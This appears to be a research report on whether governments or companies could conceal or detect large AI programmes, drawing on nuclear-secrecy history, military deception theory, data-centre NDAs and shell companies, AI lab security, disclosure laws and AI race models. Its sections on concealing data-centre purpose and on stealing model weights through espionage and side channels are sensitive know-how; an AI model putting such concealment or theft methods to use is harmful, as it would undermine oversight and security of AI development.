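The same bias makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose every secret programme runs indefinitely and has a 5% chance of exposure each year. The average secret would last 20 years. Twenty years after a group of such programmes started, a historian would know of about 64% of them, and those would have stayed secret for only about nine years on average. The other 36% would still be secret and so missing from the calculation.

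Some of the missing cases came to light later for reasons other than good intelligence. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk revealed this in 1993. Foreign governments had strongly suspected a weapons programme since satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari in 1977, but American records listed by Richelson show that the United States could not penetrate the programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq found a much larger effort to enrich uranium than Western governments had expected. The uranium store that Syria disclosed in 2026 is another such case.

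These disclosures are a better guide to how well secrecy works, because a change of government or a lost war can make a programme's files public whether or not rivals had already discovered it. But they are also a biased sample, because governments that fall may differ from those that survive, and officials often destroy documents first.

The record also omits some intelligence successes. A government that discovers a rival's secret may keep quiet to protect its source or avoid a crisis. The United States waited seven months to explain Al Kibar publicly, partly because it feared that disclosure would push Syria to retaliate against Israel. If Israel had not bombed the building, the discovery might have stayed classified much longer. So the public record leaves out programmes that nobody found and some that rivals found but never mentioned, and there is no good way to tell which group is larger.

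States also raise false alarms. The Allies feared a German bomb that was far from complete, and the United States went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. An observer who studied only real programmes would learn to treat any sign of concealment as reliable evidence of a programme. The four cases therefore show how a secret can survive or fail, but not how likely it is that a covert AI project exists or that a rival would find it.

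### Where the comparison with commercial AI fails

In 1942 the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that a country could build one in time to use it in the war. German officials did not believe this, so they did not search for a giant American project. AI has no equivalent secret, because rival developers already know that large models work and are building their own, and any government can follow the field through its products. Both want to know how far ahead a particular developer is, and none of the four programmes illustrates this well.

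A data centre's purpose is also harder to infer than a reactor's. Analysts could argue that Al Kibar made sense only as a source of plutonium, because it had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. That argument doesn't work for a data centre, because its chips have many ordinary uses. Biopreparat is the closest parallel in this respect, but its weapons work required dangerous microbes that an inspector could sample. The owner of a data centre could run a harmless model during the inspection.

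Nuclear weapons also had to pass a test that rivals could detect. The Soviet explosion of 1949 spread debris that aircraft could collect, and India's first tests of 1998 shook the ground. An AI model can become dangerously capable with no visible change to the building that houses it. Strategic surprise could therefore last longer with AI, because a rival might see no event that reveals the advance.

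Commercial AI developers have much weaker reasons for secrecy and less power to enforce it. The US government paid for the whole Manhattan Project, while an AI company has to attract investors and customers. Wartime America could ask every newspaper to avoid a subject, and the Soviet Union could stop its scientists from travelling. An American company can't do either, and its researchers can leave for a competitor. A government that took over AI development could restore some of these advantages, and some proposals for a state-run AI project take the Manhattan Project as their model. But satellites, which did not exist in 1942, could still observe its construction sites.

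Espionage could also help a rival sooner with AI than it did with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union needed four years and a huge industrial effort to build a bomb from Fuchs's description, whereas a rival with enough chips could run stolen model weights at once.

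## How deception and surprise work, according to security studies

In 1998 American analysts had satellite images of India's nuclear test site but gave no warning of the tests. Historians and political scientists have studied similar failures since the early 1960s, mostly to explain how armies achieve surprise when many people can see them preparing. These researchers were not writing about AI, so applying their ideas to data centres and models requires inference.

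### Warnings that nobody put together

In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asks why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States when its government already had many of the clues. The clues were scattered among several agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some, and security rules kept others from people who could have used them. Other reports pointed to a Japanese advance southwards or into Siberia, and Wohlstetter called such distracting material "noise". She called the useful clues "signals", but they were indicators rather than deliberate signals, because Japan had not meant anyone to see them.

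A government watching American AI in 2026 would have had similar trouble. It could easily have established that large programmes existed, but it would have struggled to decide which evidence mattered. The noise included 11 GW of announced data centres that showed no sign of construction, which obscured the scale of the programmes, and advertisements for jobs that nobody meant to fill, which obscured developers' plans. The useful clues could also have been split between agencies. If one agency counted chillers while another had a source inside a developer, secrecy rules might have stopped them from learning that they were studying the same site.

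In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling warned of "a poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on familiar dangers instead of likely ones. An observer used to gigawatt data-centre campuses might look only for more of them and miss a smaller programme that uses a much more efficient training method.

### Warnings that leaders did not act on

Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, blames political leaders more than intelligence services for failures to prepare for surprise attacks. European governments had many signs that Germany was about to attack in the west in 1940, and Stalin had plenty of warning before the German invasion of June 1941. He believed he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke Germany.

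Leaders also lose time by waiting for certainty. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes Schelling on how people cannot act until they are sure, "which is usually too late", and on dangers that everyone assumes someone else is handling. A false alarm can make leaders more reluctant to act the next time. Israel raised its alert at considerable cost in the spring of 1973, and no attack came. Egypt and Syria attacked that October, after many Israeli leaders had again judged war unlikely.

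The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* gives more recent examples, including the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 and Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025. It argues that such surprises are more than intelligence failures, and suggests that Iran had probably also misjudged American resolve.

Delay matters for AI because a rival needs so long to respond. Suppose it spots a data centre 18 months before the site opens, and needs 24 months to build its own. If it starts immediately, it will be six months behind. If its leaders first spend six months arguing about whether the site is what it seems, it will be a year behind, even though its analysts were right from the start. Surprise is therefore a matter of degree. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to classing warnings as either successes or failures. A rival could correctly expect a project but misjudge its timing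 by a year.

Betts's argument draws mostly on attacks that took place. Historians have less reason to write about leaders who rightly ignored a false warning, so the record can't show how often leaders are wrong to disbelieve one.

### Three ways to hide and three ways to show

The attacker can also contribute to the surprise. *Cheating and Deception* (Bell and Whaley, 1982) sets out a widely used framework of six deception methods, three that hide something real and three that show something false. Pappa and Dirie (2025), who build on this framework to design cyber security deceptions, call the two groups dissimulating and simulating. The last column below is an inference.

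| Method | How it works | Example | What it might obscure about an AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Makes the real thing invisible | The canyon and earth mound around Syria's reactor | Existence, scale |
| Repackaging | Disguises the real thing | Biopreparat's weapons work inside a civilian organisation | Purpose |
| Dazzling | Confuses the observer about the real thing | Allied threats to invade several parts of Europe in 1944 | Timing, purpose |
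| Mimicking | Imitates something else | Soviet command posts that looked like research facilities | Purpose |
| Inventing | Makes up something that doesn't exist | General Patton's fictional army in south-east England in 1944 | Scale |
| Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | The false threat to Calais, which kept German troops away from Normandy | Existence, timing |

The methods overlap, because most deceptions hide one thing by showing another. People who use the framework can also disagree about how to classify a deception. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against disinformation, cites, as an example of masking, the Belarusian leader Alexander Lukashenko distracting attention from protests by claiming that Western armies were at the border. That sounds more like decoying. Observers can use the framework as a checklist, but a count of how often each method occurs would not mean much.

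### How much Whaley's battles prove

Before working on this framework, Barton Whaley collected historical cases to study how deception leads to surprise. His *Stratagem* (1969) covers 68 main cases and 47 shorter examples from 1914 to 1968. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) drew partly on his research in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* and concluded that deceptions almost always bring some advantage to those who attempt them.

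Whaley's way of gathering evidence weakens that conclusion. About halfway through his research, he made it a rule to look closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. He treated lopsided casualties as another clue. He may therefore have overlooked many deceptions that surprised nobody.

If historians are more likely to find evidence of deception in battles that involved surprise, deception could look effective even if it did nothing. For example, commanders might use deception in half of all battles, with no effect on whether they achieve surprise. A historian who found 90% of the deceptions in battles with surprise, but only 40% of those in other battles, would then report deception in 45% of the battles with surprise and 20% of the others.

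In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington drew a random sample of 40 battles and found deception in 30% to 53% of military operations, compared with earlier estimates above 80%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because even at the top of that range (21 of 40 battles), the 95% confidence interval would reach only about 67%. These percentages measure how often commanders try deception, not how often it works.

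Whaley's cases are good evidence that deception can produce surprise in many settings, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much it raises the chance of surprise.

### Confusing a rival or convincing it of something false

Daniel and Herbig's essay divides deceptions by their effect on the target. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe, so it may postpone a decision or spread its forces thinly. Misleading deception makes one false possibility so convincing that the target prepares for that and little else. The Allies used both in 1944. Under Plan Bodyguard they threatened Scandinavia, France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, while through Fortitude South they persuaded the Germans that the main landing would come at Calais. Powerful German units were still waiting there six weeks after the landings in Normandy.

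Whaley thought the best result was an enemy who was "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". He also thought that adding more possibilities brought diminishing returns. If the target considers *n* possibilities equally likely and can prepare for only one, then:

Chance of preparing for the wrong one = 1 − 1/*n*

A target that guesses at random among equally likely possibilities has a 50% chance of being wrong with two possibilities, 67% with three and 89% with nine. Whaley estimates that going from three to nine would at least triple the deceiver's work, but it raises the chance of a wrong guess by only 22 percentage points.

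A data centre has some of this ambiguity even without deception, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' queries or run scientific simulations, and an observer may not be able to tell which is the main use. Missed construction dates can cause similar confusion about timing, whether or not anyone intends it. To mislead a rival about the data centre's purpose, the owner would have to make the rival nearly certain of one false use.

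Daniel and colleagues found that deceptions meant to mislead a target tend to end up only confusing it if it hesitates. They also distinguish three aims of deception: changing what the target believes, changing what it does, and benefiting from what it does. A deceiver can achieve the first aim and still lose. For example, a state that convinced a rival that its AI programme was larger than it was might only cause the rival to build faster.

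### Why existing beliefs help the deceiver

In 1941 Stalin expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before it attacked. The idea seems to have started as an international rumour, which Hitler then reinforced. Dozens of clues to the German plan reached the Soviet Union, but Stalin dismissed the warnings as Allied provocation.

The rule for revising odds helps explain why a lie works better if the target already half believes it. An observer who thinks there is a 90% chance that a data centre is purely commercial has odds of 9 to 1. The owner can let out contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of up to 9 before the observer's odds fall below even. If the observer starts at 20%, the owner needs supporting evidence with a ratio of 4 to bring the odds up to even.

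People may resist contrary evidence even more than this rule allows. Richards Heuer, who contributed to the collection by Daniel and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people briefly saw playing cards, some with the colours swapped, such as red spades. Even after people knew about the swapped cards, they identified them more slowly and less accurately than normal ones. In another experiment, people looked at a series of drawings in which a man gradually became a woman. They went on seeing a man after a fresh observer would have seen a woman. An analyst who had watched a commercial campus for years might similarly overlook a slow change in its use.

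The target's beliefs about the deceiver's capabilities limit which lies will work. In 1943 the Allies pretended to be about to invade France, but German intelligence thought that Britain lacked the resources, and the deception largely failed. The following year the Allies had 35 to 40 divisions available and pretended to have twice as many. Similarly, a state known to be short of AI chips would struggle to convince outsiders that it had a huge secret cluster.

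Deceivers can sometimes reverse a target's belief. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British planted false plans on a corpse for the Germans to find, and Hitler changed his orders to prepare for an attack on Sardinia. But Daniel and colleagues found many more successful deceptions that exploited existing beliefs than ones that reversed them.

Targets can also reject the truth because it looks too good. Whaley surveyed ten intelligence windfalls, five genuine and five planted. The targets believed all the planted ones and discounted four of the genuine ones. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a rival that obtained a developer's real plans might hesitate to believe them.

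### Why independent sources help the target

A false story has to hold up against every source the target can check. During the Second World War, the British controlled Germany's entire spy network in Britain, and German air reconnaissance was declining. Germany therefore had little information that contradicted the double agents. In the Mediterranean and North Africa, the British could not control all the German agents, and their deceptions were less precise and less predictable.

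A deceiver with an 80% chance of keeping the truth out of any one source has only a 33% chance of keeping it out of five independent ones, because the chances multiply, as they do when investigators combine detection methods. Five newspapers that repeat the same company statement count as one source, so the deceiver's chance would remain 80%.

A deceiver can reduce the risk of contradiction by keeping most of the story true. One wartime expert thought a deception should be 80% to 90% true. In a primer for the US Army War College, Caddell distinguishes between fabricating information and manipulating true information. Accurate details about a data centre's size and customers could therefore make a false account of its purpose more believable, even though confirming those details would not confirm the purpose.

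### Why existence is harder to hide than purpose or progress

Whaley thought perfect secrecy was almost impossible for a large operation that takes a long time to prepare, because too many people know about it and too much activity is visible. But a deceiver can offer a false explanation for what observers see. In 1941 Germany could not hide its troops on the Soviet border, so it presented the build-up as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain.

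The owner of a large AI programme would face the same problem. To hide its existence, the owner would have to prevent satellites, suppliers, utilities and employees from revealing it. The owner could hide its purpose more easily, because only one harmless explanation would need to remain credible. Much of the evidence, such as cooling plant and chip purchases, would be as consistent with a commercial service as with a secret military project.

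The scale of an AI effort can be partly hidden, because outsiders can estimate it only roughly from a data centre's power and cooling. Progress is easier to hide, since a model can improve without any change to the building. The date when its owner plans to use the model is also easier to hide.

All this applies to projects that need large and distinctive buildings. A project with only 1,000 H100-equivalents could hide its existence much more easily.

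### What deception costs

A strategic deception needs central direction because groups telling separate stories may contradict one another. In the Second World War, only the highest authorities could approve the largest deceptions, and small specialist groups coordinated agents' reports, radio traffic and dummy camps. Even so, people lost track, and during the 1943 deception about invading France, Lieutenant General Morgan wrote a letter pleading to know "who tells who what and when". The owner of an AI programme would have to keep a false story consistent with new facts for years.

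Deceivers often mislead their own side as well. A German general who reviewed his army's experience regarded this as a normal result of keeping a deception secret. If a state hid an AI programme from its allies, they might plan around a false schedule or mistake the programme for a hostile one. Staff who don't know what a project is for can't point out mistakes in its plans.

A deceiver who is exposed loses credibility. Suppose that every innocent owner denies having a secret project, and observers think only 20% of guilty owners would do so. A denial then multiplies the odds of innocence by five. If an exposed lie convinces observers that 90% of guilty owners would issue a denial, later denials multiply those odds by only about 1.1. Honest owners would also become harder to believe, as would a government that needed a rival to trust its assurances under an AI agreement.

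A deceiver also has to find out whether the story is working. The British could follow German reactions through Ultra, their codebreaking operation. Organisations that publish estimates of data-centre capacity may unintentionally give a deceiver the same kind of feedback, whereas intelligence agencies can keep their estimates secret. Even with good feedback, the benefits of deception are hard to measure. R. F. Hesketh, who worked on Fortitude, cautioned deception planners against claiming credit for results that had other causes.

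### From battles to programmes lasting years

The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) lists both unexpected attacks and new weapons and capabilities as types of strategic surprise, so the concept can apply to a development programme. But the evidence comes overwhelmingly from military operations. Of Whaley's 68 main cases, only Hiroshima, which he links to the atomic bomb programme, is clearly about a new technology that took years to develop.

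A deception before a battle usually has to last only until the attack. If a deception had a 2% chance of failing each week, it would have an 89% chance of lasting six weeks but only a 21% chance of lasting 18 months. The success of wartime deceptions is therefore a poor guide to whether a state could mislead rivals for as long as it takes to build a data centre, let alone for the several years a programme might last.

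A longer programme also gives the deceiver more time to make changes gradually. Before February 1942 Germany slowly increased its jamming of British coastal radar, and the operators grew so used to it that two German warships passed through the English Channel undetected. An analyst watching a data centre can guard against this by comparing images taken years apart, as the Americans did to expose the Soviet command posts.

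Time pressure affects targets too. Daniel and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people rely most on existing beliefs when they are relaxed or under great stress, and are more open to contrary evidence when they have an important decision to make and time to consider it. A government watching a multi-year AI programme might have the time but feel no need to decide, so it could remain complacent for longer than a government expecting an invasion.

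Wohlstetter's and Betts's explanations apply to AI better than the success rates do, because they concern how organisations handle information and how leaders respond to it. Both tasks could be harder in a long programme, as irrelevant information accumulates and no attack date forces a decision. Independent sources should also be valuable in judging AI programmes. Wartime Britain could mislead Germany partly because it controlled most of what Germany could learn, and an AI developer watched by commercial satellites and foreign intelligence agencies could hardly have that much control.

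## What AI companies conceal now, and what limits them

An AI developer can't hide a large campus from satellites for long, but it can keep outsiders from learning for a time who is building it. American technology companies routinely do this, mostly for commercial reasons. They mainly conceal their identity from landowners, residents and competitors, rather than from foreign governments.

### Shell companies, code names and unnamed tenants

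A data-centre developer often approaches a town while still comparing sites. It may buy land through a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and a name that doesn't identify the real buyer. Planning documents may use a code name for the project, and officials often sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what the developer tells them.

One reason for the secrecy is that land prices can soar once sellers know a very rich company is interested, as Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data* points out. Quartz (2026) describes a landowner who was offered 35 times what they had paid in 1988, but who could find out who was behind the offer only by signing an NDA.

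Non-disclosure agreements can hide a data centre project for nearly two years. Wisconsin Watch's *Use of NDAs for Wisconsin data centers wider than previously known* (2026) reports that the state's economic development agency signed them for five sites. In August 2023 the agency signed two with a shell company called Balloonist LLC. One covered a Meta data centre in Beaver Dam, which the public heard about 19 months later, and the other covered a proposal in Menomonie, which was announced after 23 months. Satellites could not have given earlier warning, because a project at that stage exists only on paper.

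A foreign intelligence service would probably have learned of these projects if it had looked. State officials, local officials, landowners, utilities and contractors may all know part of the secret, and an NDA does nothing to protect their computers. Reusing a shell company also makes it less effective. Anyone who knew that Balloonist had acted for Meta's site in Beaver Dam had a reason to suspect Meta in Menomonie too. Once building starts, workers "tell the whole town", according to a communications adviser to developers quoted by Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*

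The early notice would have been less reliable than an image of cleared land. By October 2026, three of the five Wisconsin projects were under construction, one was paused, and the developer's plan for the fifth had been dropped after local opposition.

An NDA is also poor evidence that a project is unusual. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that researchers found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 data-centre projects in Virginia, or about 81%. Even if every covert AI project used one, finding an NDA would multiply the odds that a project is covert by only about 1.2.

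Code names conceal even less. Officials in Louisiana signed NDAs for "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", which turned out to be a 300 MW campus for the developer Applied Digital. Environmental permit documents for "Project Louie" in Indiana describe six data-centre buildings, so a reader could learn the project's purpose and rough size without knowing who would use it.

The name of a data centre's tenant can stay secret after the building opens. In June 2025 the cloud company Oracle told investors that it had signed a contract worth more than $30 billion a year, but did not name the customer. Journalists soon identified it as OpenAI. This secrecy mainly affects competitors and independent analysts, since the landlord, lenders and network suppliers may all know who the tenant is. A state might find it harder to learn how tenants divide a shared site and what they run there than to learn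 their names, because fewer people know these details and they can change from week to week.

### What technical reports leave out

Developers often publish a technical report with a new model, and outsiders can sometimes use it to work out how much computing the training took. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 said that its largest model had 405 billion parameters, or weights, and had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A standard approximation is:

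Training calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Multiplying Llama 3's parameter count by its number of training tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its training. If a developer withholds either number, as OpenAI did with the size of GPT-4, outsiders have to work from the number of chips, the length of training and the share of capacity used, and they may have to guess all three. If each guess is 1.5 times the true value, the estimate will be about 3.4 times too high.

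These omissions mainly keep competitors from copying a method, though they also leave customers and academic researchers less informed. They hinder a foreign state more than the use of a shell company does, because the state would need a source inside the company or access to its computers to learn the missing details.

### How secure data centres and laboratories are

Two reports in 2025 concluded that leading intelligence services could probably get that access. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. They run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and laboratory staff, and inspected a data centre in November 2024 with a team of former operators.

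The April 2025 report also cites insiders' claims that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One security expert said that defences against most standard operations by leading intelligence services would take at least 18 months to two years to install. A company that began when the report appeared would have finished in October 2026 at the earliest. Defences against the most determined attacks would almost certainly require new buildings.

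Readers can't check much of this, because most of the sources are anonymous and the report's authors redacted many technical details. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes one theft of intellectual property from a large company's AI data centre that the authors had heard about, but it doesn't name the company. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security appeared outdated. Greg Allen, an expert at a Washington think tank, noted that criminal gangs had already hacked Nvidia and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable. His argument makes successful espionage plausible, but it doesn't show that China has penetrated every laboratory.

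*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a more cautious report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It concludes that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attacks, and that no security standard exists specifically for them. It also reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. If companies don't have to report breaches, the public record understates how often they happen.

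Both reports describe the defences as weak, but they rely mainly on expert opinion, and some of the same experts may have contributed to both. Asher Brass Gershovich co-wrote the IAPS report and also led the RAND study of algorithmic insights. The reports support treating theft by a leading state as a serious possibility, but they can't show how much such states have already taken.

Harris and Harris also argue that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does, because American agencies don't spy on American companies. If so, a company's secrecy could keep its own government from learning about its work without preventing a rival from doing so.

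### Equipment emissions and foreign suppliers

A chip's power use and the electromagnetic fields around it change with the calculations it performs. Equipment can also give off revealing sounds and vibrations. In a side-channel attack, someone measures these signals to try to infer what the chip is doing. Harris and Harris saw a demonstration in which attackers worked out the design of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone.

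A side channel is most dangerous when the secret is short. At one bit per second, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about four minutes, while leaking a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years. Even at a million bits per second, the weights would take about three months. A thief who had the key would still need a copy of the encrypted weights. Harris and Harris think some states may be able to extract weights directly through side channels, but they redacted their main evidence. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, and notes that the hardware is hard for independent researchers to study because its designs are secret.

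Emissions get weaker with distance, so guarded land around a building helps conceal them, as do walls and shielding. These defences are less useful against a measuring device already inside the building, which is one reason foreign suppliers matter. A manufacturer, or someone who tampers with its products, could hide surveillance equipment in a power supply or cooling system before delivery. According to Harris and Harris, the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components. IAPS considers Chinese products especially risky, but warns that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable.

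A supplier can reveal a good deal without tampering with anything. A company that sells transformers to a data centre knows how many were ordered, how much power they can carry and when they are due. If the supplier's government demanded those records, that government could estimate the site's power before a satellite could photograph the cooling plant.

Large customers can be a risk for the same reason. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report about a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. The relationship alone doesn't show that she obtained any secrets.

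### What makes companies disclose

Companies that raise money from the public have to tell investors about important contracts and risks. SpaceX's prospectus gave a processor count for Colossus 2, and Oracle's filing gave the value of a contract without the customer's name. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to tell private investors more than they tell the public, because those investors can sign NDAs. Developers also have to attract customers, so they publish test results and advertise new computing capacity.

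Hiring can reveal a project before its owner is ready to announce it. The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat* reports that residents of one Maryland county learned from an Amazon job advertisement that a data centre was coming. They later found out that a county commissioner had signed a non-disclosure agreement in March 2025.

New state laws will add to what permits already reveal. Mondaq's *Governor Signs Seven Data Center Bills* (2026) describes a California law that, from January 2027, will require owners of data centres of 10 MW or more to disclose energy use when they apply for a local permit and then report to the state every year. New Jersey will require reports twice a year, with separate figures for cooling and computing energy, according to Good Good Good. If regulators publish those figures for each site, observers will know the average IT power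 that Epoch AI now has to estimate from cooling units.

Laws on AI models require different information. The table shows the main duties of large developers as of late 2026.

| Law | Status | What developers must disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Notice that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ training calculations | European Commission |
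| | | Technical documentation, including training computation | EU and national regulators, on request |
| | | Summary of training data | The public |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety policy, and a report with each new frontier model | The public |
| | | Serious incidents, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | State emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety policy | The public |
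| | | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | State regulator |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish its chip count or training methods. Regulators receive the most sensitive information in confidence, and California lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Regulators therefore learn more from these laws than rivals do. But a foreign intelligence service might try to steal the confidential reports, especially California's summaries of risks from unreleased models.

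These laws would reveal little about a secret government project. The EU act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a state that wanted to hide a project could exempt it from its own rules.

### Whether the secrecy is justified

Residents object that by the time they hear of a data centre, officials may already have agreed to tax breaks and supplies of water and power. Developers reply that they need confidentiality to negotiate. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, told NPR that he uses NDAs mainly because of securities law, since officials who know about an unannounced campus could break insider-trading rules without realising it. He admitted that NDAs feel "sneaky to people".

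His legal reason applies only until the company announces the project. Louisiana announced Applied Digital's campus in May 2026, but at a town hall in June, officials and company representatives acknowledged that they would not release an environmental study of it. Concerns about land prices and competing towns also end once the developer buys its site.

Louisiana's economic development secretary argues that NDAs make companies willing to tell officials more. But the state's West Feliciana Parish secured a $10 billion data centre without them and published the full agreement, along with documents on water and power. A large project can therefore go ahead without NDAs, though one case doesn't show that every developer would accept those terms.

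The security case for withholding engineering plans is stronger. Harris and Harris warn that a cheap attack on the right component could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. Residents can usually judge a project without detailed drawings of its power and cooling systems. They need to know who owns it and how much water and electricity it will use, and most of that information would hardly help a saboteur.

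Public opposition has made secrecy riskier for developers. Local opponents disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026). But opposition also gives developers a reason to keep a project quiet until it is too late for opponents to stop it. In a poll reported in *Amazon promises more local funding and less secrecy around data centers* (The Indian Express), 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community.

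Microsoft promised in March 2026 to stop signing NDAs with local governments, but its announcement did not mention state agencies. Amazon dropped NDAs for all government agencies in October. Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026) reports that Amazon's older agreements remain in place, and that contractors had signed some of the agreements for its projects. OpenAI made a similar promise in November, with exceptions for some business information. Saxena notes that its Wisconsin project still relies on two NDAs that its partners signed with the state.

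State legislatures have been reluctant to ban such NDAs. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states had proposed bans by August 2026, but with little success, according to Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). Florida legislators removed a ban from a data-centre bill after pressure from business, the Miami Herald reports.

Ending these NDAs would also help foreign governments, though probably not much. In the Wisconsin cases it would have given them up to 23 months' extra notice of a project, but they would still have had to wait for construction to learn whether the developer would build it.

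## Models of races in which capabilities are hidden or known

Foreign governments learn a little more when a developer gives up a secrecy agreement, but whether that makes the world safer depends on how they respond. Game theorists have studied this with simple models of technology races. The models do not use data from real AI developers, but they help show when secrecy reduces or increases the danger.

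### The choice between speed and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

Score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins the race and builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If enmity is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

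µ measures how much differences in capability matter relative to cutting corners. If µ is 2, the strongest possible team's advantage over the weakest is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If µ is close to 0, risk-taking decides the race, and every team takes almost no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They compare three conditions. With two teams, the winner's safety level is as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

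| What the teams know | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ ÷ 2*e* |
| Only their own capability | Own capability ÷ (*e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Lead over the rival ÷ *e* |

In the first condition, both teams see an even chance of winning and choose the same safety level. In the second, a strong team expects to win even if it takes precautions, while a weak team takes more risk. In the third, the second-placed team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which its rival would not find it worthwhile to overtake.

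Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the condition in which teams do not know even their own capability, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that test every new model on benchmarks know much more about their own capability, so the other two conditions, in which teams know only their own capability or every team's, are now more realistic.

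### A worked example

With two teams, a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety level is half its capability when each team knows only its own capability. When each team also knows the other's capability, the winner's safety level equals its lead in capability.

| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
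| 1.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| Average over all possible pairs | | 33% | 42% |

In the first row, the rival would score 0.4 with no precautions, and the leader would score 0.6 with complete safety. Once the leader knows the rival cannot catch up, it has no reason to take risks. In the second row, the rival would score 1.4 with no precautions, so the leader would fall behind if its safety level were above 0.2. If the leader did not know the rival's capability, it would choose the same safety level in both cases.

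This race is more dangerous, on average, when the teams know each other's capabilities. If neither team knew even its own capability, both would choose complete safety and there would be no risk. Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern "the curse of too much information".

The result depends on enmity and on µ. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, the average risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams also know each other's, so openness is safer. The teams in that race are all fairly weak, and weak teams take risks when they can't see their rivals' capabilities. When they can see those capabilities and care less about who wins, even a small lead lets the leader be careful.

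Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams in the original example, the risk rises to 60% if they know nothing and to about 67% in each of the other two conditions. But when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, adding teams can lower it. If µ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

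### What changes when luck matters

The highest score always wins in that model, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker of two states win some of the time. Each state tries to maximise its expected payoff:

Payoff = own safety × chance of winning + (1 − enmity) × rival's safety × rival's chance of winning

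Its chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on a number *m*, called decisiveness:

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

Here exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, and the example above shows both. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety. Decisiveness largely determines which effect is stronger.

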